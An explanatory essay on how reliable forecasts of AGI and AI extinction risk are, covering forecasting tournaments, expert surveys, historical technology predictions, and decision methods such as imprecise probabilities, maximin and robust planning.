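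Forecasts about mathematics also seem to have been too cautious. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by 2050. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters asked in summer 2026 gave this only a 5% chance of happening that year. Alexander cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress.

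But forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers about six years later, and judged that on the whole the experts had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The AI 2027 team expected faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who moves every expert date earlier assumes that the errors of the past few years will continue.

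### What a good record on other questions is worth

One response to these failures is to look for better forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") on identical questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave a 60% probability to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%.

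The bots' average score against the professionals was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus found that it had risen to −1.25 by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. The summer score is equivalent to forecasting 59.8% where the professionals forecast 60%. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

Even these tournaments have too few questions to measure such small differences reliably. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Because results vary so much between questions, distinguishing a true gap of 1.25 points from no gap would take roughly 800 questions. There have been no resolved questions about the arrival of AGI.

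The tournament questions also resolve within months. Typical ones from the spring were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Forecasters can look up last quarter's deliveries and soon find out if they were wrong. A strong record on such questions is evidence that someone reads the rules carefully, finds relevant base rates and doesn't overreact to headlines. These skills should also help with forecasting AGI, but forecasters would still have no base rate for it.

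One habit that works well on short questions could even mislead. The instructions that Metaculus gives its own bots tell them that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Imagine two forecasters who are asked every quarter for ten years whether AGI will arrive in the next three months. One always says 0.5% and the other always says 5%. Over the 40 quarters, these add up to very different views of the decade:

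1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If one forecaster gives AGI a 0.5% chance of arriving in a given quarter and another gives it 5%, their Brier scores after a quarter without AGI are 0.000025 and 0.0025. Both scores look nearly perfect, and nobody would notice the difference on a quarterly leaderboard with hundreds of other questions.

Researchers can test whether forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of question. Alexander describes one such test by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. The test dates from about a year before Alexander's account, and newer systems may do better. But if forecasting skill weakened between questions this similar, there is little reason to assume that it extends to questions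 about AGI.

The 2022 tournament offers more direct evidence. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the others, so identifying them would not have shown which long-range view to believe. A question in the same tournament about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will be a closer test. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability, and experts gave it 9%.

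Averaging more forecasts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but if most people share an error, such as expecting AI to slow down, the average will still contain it, even in a survey of 2,778 people.

### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

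Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, so people often turn to famous forecasts of other technologies. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard reportedly thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, but he was running the first reactor by the end of 1942. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew in 1903.

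Yudkowsky, and later Ord in *The Precipice*, told all three stories to warn against trusting experts who say that a technology is impossible or far away. In a reply titled *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird (2020) agrees with the warning but finds the stories weaker than they sound, taking much of the evidence from Ord's own footnotes.

The timing was no coincidence, because Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove it wrong. Historians dispute whether Szilard's idea came the next day, and Rutherford may have been trying to hide a possible weapon. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent, and a single outcome can't show whether that was a bad forecast. Wright's prediction is known only from a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered it, improved it for his audience, or said it to his brother in a moment of frustration.

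Some readers thought Aird was too kind to the experts. One pointed out that he hadn't shown any of the stories to be false, and that a forecast that provokes its own refutation makes the future look less predictable. Another argued that Fermi's 10% doesn't help much, because it means that four years before the reactor ran, one of the best-placed people in the world still thought a chain reaction would probably not work. And if experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public can't learn from their statements whether a technology is close. This is a good argument for asking experts for numbers, even if those numbers are flawed.

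Aird's more important objection is about how the stories were chosen. Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident statements that some technology was far off. A writer who wants three good stories of failure could find them whether 1% of the statements were wrong, giving ten failures, or 99%, giving 990. The stories are almost equally likely in both cases, so they are almost no evidence of how often experts are wrong. They do show that a confident denial from a leading expert can be wrong, and Ord's advice not to bet our lives on one needs little more support than that.

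### Ninety-five predictions of AI

Collecting every forecast one can find, including the dull ones, avoids relying on hand-picked examples. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did this for AI, using a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between about 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives.

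Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was based on an error. In 2016 Katja Grace, who also led the researcher surveys, noticed that their database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. The 95 predictions therefore don't show that experts know no more about AI's arrival than other people.

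Published predictions also don't give a fair picture of how often people are too optimistic. Every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 was wrong, because human-level AI had not arrived. Until it does, only forecasts that were too early can fail. Someone who said in 1960 that it would not arrive for 200 years can't be proven wrong until it arrives. The people who publish predictions may also be unusually excited about the subject.

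The clustering at 15 to 25 years is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that people choose a date close enough to matter but too far away to embarrass them soon. The 2023 survey's date for AI being able to do every task and the 2026 panel's median of 2050 were both 24 years away. But earlier surveys in the same series as the 2023 one gave 45 years in 2016 and 37 in 2022. Researchers who were only choosing a safe distance wouldn't have cut it almost in half, so at least some of the change was probably a response to progress in AI.

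## Should decisions rest on these probabilities?

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecasters are right. A ministry deciding this year whether to license large AI systems, or to fund a team that tests them, will hear estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should set aside estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. They object only to using these estimates in public policy. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them to anyone, but a government that restricts what people may do has to justify itself, because in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

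### The case for setting the numbers aside

A forecaster could try to justify an estimate with past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on the data it chooses, but that is accurate enough for its business. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no forecast has a single correct class, but they think the problem is far worse for extinction by AI. None of these cases shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

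A forecaster could also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer larger impacts are, so they can estimate how often an enormous one occurs. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory. Some models assume that AGI needs about as much computation as the brain, but this assumption is much less well supported than any in the asteroid calculation and has no bearing on loss of control.

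That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Both groups gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might produce, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

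Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record, which could be a reason to trust someone's unexplained judgement, can't show whether that person exaggerates the probabilities of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except when it is below 1%, when they report 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, we would need about a trillion forecasts from each with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with a score based on the logarithm of the probability.

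Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. If someone correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. So if none happens, the estimates were probably too high. But those events would also have to resemble extinction by AI, so the missing reference class is a more serious problem than the number of questions.

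Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to go into AI safety research or forecasting. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

### Does the argument cover the arrival of AGI?

The argument is much weaker for the date of AGI. Davidson's reference classes are poor but not empty, and models of AI progress use measurable quantities, such as chip prices and time horizons. Forecasts of intermediate results can be checked within months. Most estimates of the probability of AGI within ten or twenty years are also well above 1%, so the difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events matters less.

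Narayanan and Kapoor treat milestones in AI separately for similar reasons, and accept that a forecaster who has predicted some of them correctly is more likely to predict others. Their main worry about these forecasts is how the milestones are defined. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, because the question defined a match by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought such results wouldn't even show whether AI could replace workers, so the forecast was of little use to a government.

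Davidson's definition of AGI is demanding enough that meeting it would matter for policy. A credence in AGI by 2035 can inform decisions that depend only on AGI's arrival, such as when to expand retraining. It doesn't by itself give the probability of a catastrophe, which depends on further steps like those in Carlsmith's list.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want early warning of AI that automates AI research. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless people redesigned them.

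They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents produced. They plan to repeat such tests regularly. They also want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risks.

None of this requires estimating a probability of extinction. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which defends the same general approach, warns policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". But the view that AI will improve quickly while institutions change slowly is also a prediction, though not a numerical one.

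### Words instead of numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that numbers at least let people compare their beliefs, whereas words like Fermi's "remote" do not. When 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to common expressions of likelihood, their answers for the same expression varied widely.

Numbers can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction by AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the national power grid, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to 1 in 1,000. Then her present estimate should be at least

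0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times what she said. If she had called the attack "unlikely" and the risk "remote", nobody could have noticed.

Published numbers also make forecasters accountable. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Anyone can score the crowd's forecasts and see when they changed. This is a good reason to write probabilities down, but it doesn't make a probability of extinction accurate enough to act on. Unlike extinction, war has precedents, and the Ukraine question was settled within months.

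A different reply is that doubt about an estimate also undermines confidence that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in that claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a policy, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

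In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) thinks governments should act on AI without exact probabilities, as they have on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, each with some precedent, such as the extinctions caused by invasive species. Narayanan and Kapoor reject much the same precedents.

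Tokson relies on a survey and reports that most of the AI experts in it gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on how the question was worded.

Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so it would support costly defences against an alien invasion. Restrictions on AI also have a worst case, such as a pandemic that a more advanced AI could have stopped. Tokson avoids the first problem by applying the rule only when the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", but judging that requires at least a rough probability.

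Even an accurate probability may not help a government choose a policy. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth and engineers will almost certainly deflect it. The probability of a disaster is then close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. Forecasts of extinction by AI rarely specify which precautions they assume. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who know that an event has a 20% chance still have little idea whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of the event with and without a given policy.

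### A range instead of one number

The marathon runner has figures of 30% from her city, 80% from her club and 60% from her coach. She could decide that her evidence supports no single number and report a range of 30% to 80%. Theories of imprecise probability allow a person's credence to be a range like this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a state of mind to a committee. Each member has exact credences that obey the usual rules of probability, and the person firmly believes only what all the members agree on. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately.

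A range can show how much evidence lies behind a belief. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed or examined a second coin. Someone using single numbers might give heads a probability of 50% for both coins, while someone using ranges would give a narrow range around 50% for the first and a wide range for the second.

To see how a range affects a decision, suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparing for AGI. If AGI arrives by 2036, the preparation prevents a loss of $50 billion, and otherwise the money is wasted. If p is the probability of AGI by 2036, the expected gain in billions of dollars is

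50p − 1

which is positive when p is above 1/50, or 2%. Davidson's low and high estimates for 2036 were 1% and 18%. At 1% the government should expect to lose $0.5 billion, and at 18% it should expect to gain $8 billion, so the range leaves the choice open. With a range of 4% to 18%, every member of the committee would expect a gain of at least $1 billion. The decision would be settled, although the forecast would still be very uncertain.

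| Loss that spending $1 billion prevents | Worth spending above | With a range of 1% to 18% | With a range of 4% to 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.5% | Spend | Spend |
| $50 billion | 2% | Open | Spend |
| $10 billion | 10% | Open | Open |
| $4 billion | 25% | Don't spend | Don't spend |

It therefore helps to calculate the threshold before arguing about the forecast. In the first and last rows, people whose probabilities for AGI differ by a factor of 18 should still make the same choice. But the threshold is also uncertain. If the preparation prevents only half of the $50 billion loss, the threshold rises from 2% to 4%.

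### When a range gives no verdict

Someone who gives a range instead of a single number has to justify two endpoints, and each can be as arbitrary as the single number. Davidson's 1% isn't a natural boundary, and his lowest reasonable first-trial probability would have given about 0.5%. In the $50 billion case, moving the lower end from 1.9% to 2.1% settles a question that was open.

Choosing the widest possible range doesn't solve this. If evidence doubles the odds of AGI, a range of 1% to 18% becomes roughly 2% to 31%. But a committee whose members hold every credence from 0 to 1 will still cover that whole range after any amount of such evidence. The range has to exclude some values at the start, and choosing which ones takes judgement.

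The committee also needs a rule for cases where its members disagree. One rule is to judge each option by its worst expected result across the range. In the $50 billion case, preparing costs $1 billion and the expected loss from not preparing is between $0.5 billion and $9 billion, so the government should prepare under this rule. But this lets the most pessimistic member decide. A more permissive rule allows any option that at least one member prefers, so here the government may either prepare or not.

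Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets to argue against permissive rules. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is a range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, then immediately offers bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Your range includes values above and below both thresholds, so a permissive rule lets you refuse both bets, even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

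Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact credences. You could avoid the mistake by always acting on the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then you would make the same choices as someone whose credence was exactly 45%, and the range would have no purpose.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Elga's argument found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets. Elga acknowledged this in a correction, though the rule has odd results in other cases. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices.

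A government can avoid Elga's trap by considering related measures together. One programme might be worth its cost only if AGI comes early, and another only if it comes late. Each could look optional by itself, even if the two together would be worth their cost in either case.

### Plans that work in several futures

Robust decision making, a method developed mainly at the research organisation RAND, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan by computer under many models and assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They want a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. Water planners in Southern California have used the method to prepare for climate change.

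The table gives a made-up example for AGI. The costs, in billions of dollars, include the preparation and any harm it fails to prevent. A plan's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | AGI by 2030, with clear warnings | AGI in the 2040s | No AGI this century | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 10 | 0 | 38 |
| Full programme now | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
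| Small programme, expanded after a warning | 20 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

The small programme is the cheapest plan in only one of the three futures, but in the other two it costs at most $8 billion more than the cheapest plan.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of planning in their 2026 RAND report. They advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as exact numbers to optimise around, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They favour investments that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Security measures, they argue, should respond to what AI has been shown to do. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are measurable, but governments need to build the systems for delivering it years in advance.

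The RAND report also proposes triggers for reassessing plans. Two examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. AI may soon meet the first trigger. At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to two working weeks, or 80 hours, in less than six months. AI would still succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, so officials could disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

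Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as automatic "trip wires". They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. They think the right response is hard to specify in advance. This caution is sensible, but a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. A government could at least commit to publishing a review within a month after a trigger is reached.

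Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of their RAND report, which people then checked and revised. The reviewers found invented citations in the drafts, and the published version still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about expert predictions. Readers should therefore take facts from the sources the report cites, but they can judge its planning advice by the reasoning behind it.

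### Are the probabilities only hidden?

The table of plans contains no probabilities, but the planners had to choose which futures to include. Suppose they add one in which AGI arrives by 2028 without any warning. Waiting would then cost $60 billion, the full programme $20 billion and the small programme $50 billion. The small programme's largest regret rises from $8 billion to $30 billion, while the full programme's stays at $12 billion, so the full programme becomes the better choice. Planners who leave this future out because it seems far-fetched are judging its probability.

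If the original three futures are equally likely, the small programme costs $9 billion on average and the full one $12 billion. With a probability q for the future without warning, the full programme has the lower expected cost when

12(1 − q) + 20q < 9(1 − q) + 50q

which means when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Comparing the largest regrets, however, favours the full programme as soon as the extra future is on the list, even if its probability is one in a million. The advice from Sarma and colleagues to base security measures on the shorter of the "plausible" timelines depends on a similar judgement, because someone has to decide which timelines are plausible.

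Robust planning can still reduce how much people need to agree on. A planner who puts the chance of AGI without warning at 15% and one who puts it at 60% can both support the full programme, because both estimates are above the 9% threshold. They can also both support cheap measures such as testing AI systems, which can be worth their cost at almost any probability in dispute.

A ban on large training runs is a harder case. It would sacrifice a great deal if the danger is tiny and could prevent an immense loss if it isn't, so the probability of disaster at which a ban becomes worthwhile is likely to fall within the range of credible estimates. Changing the method won't produce a better estimate, so a government needs a principle for acting without one. Narayanan and Kapoor's presumption in favour of freedom weighs against a ban, while Tokson's maximin rule supports it.
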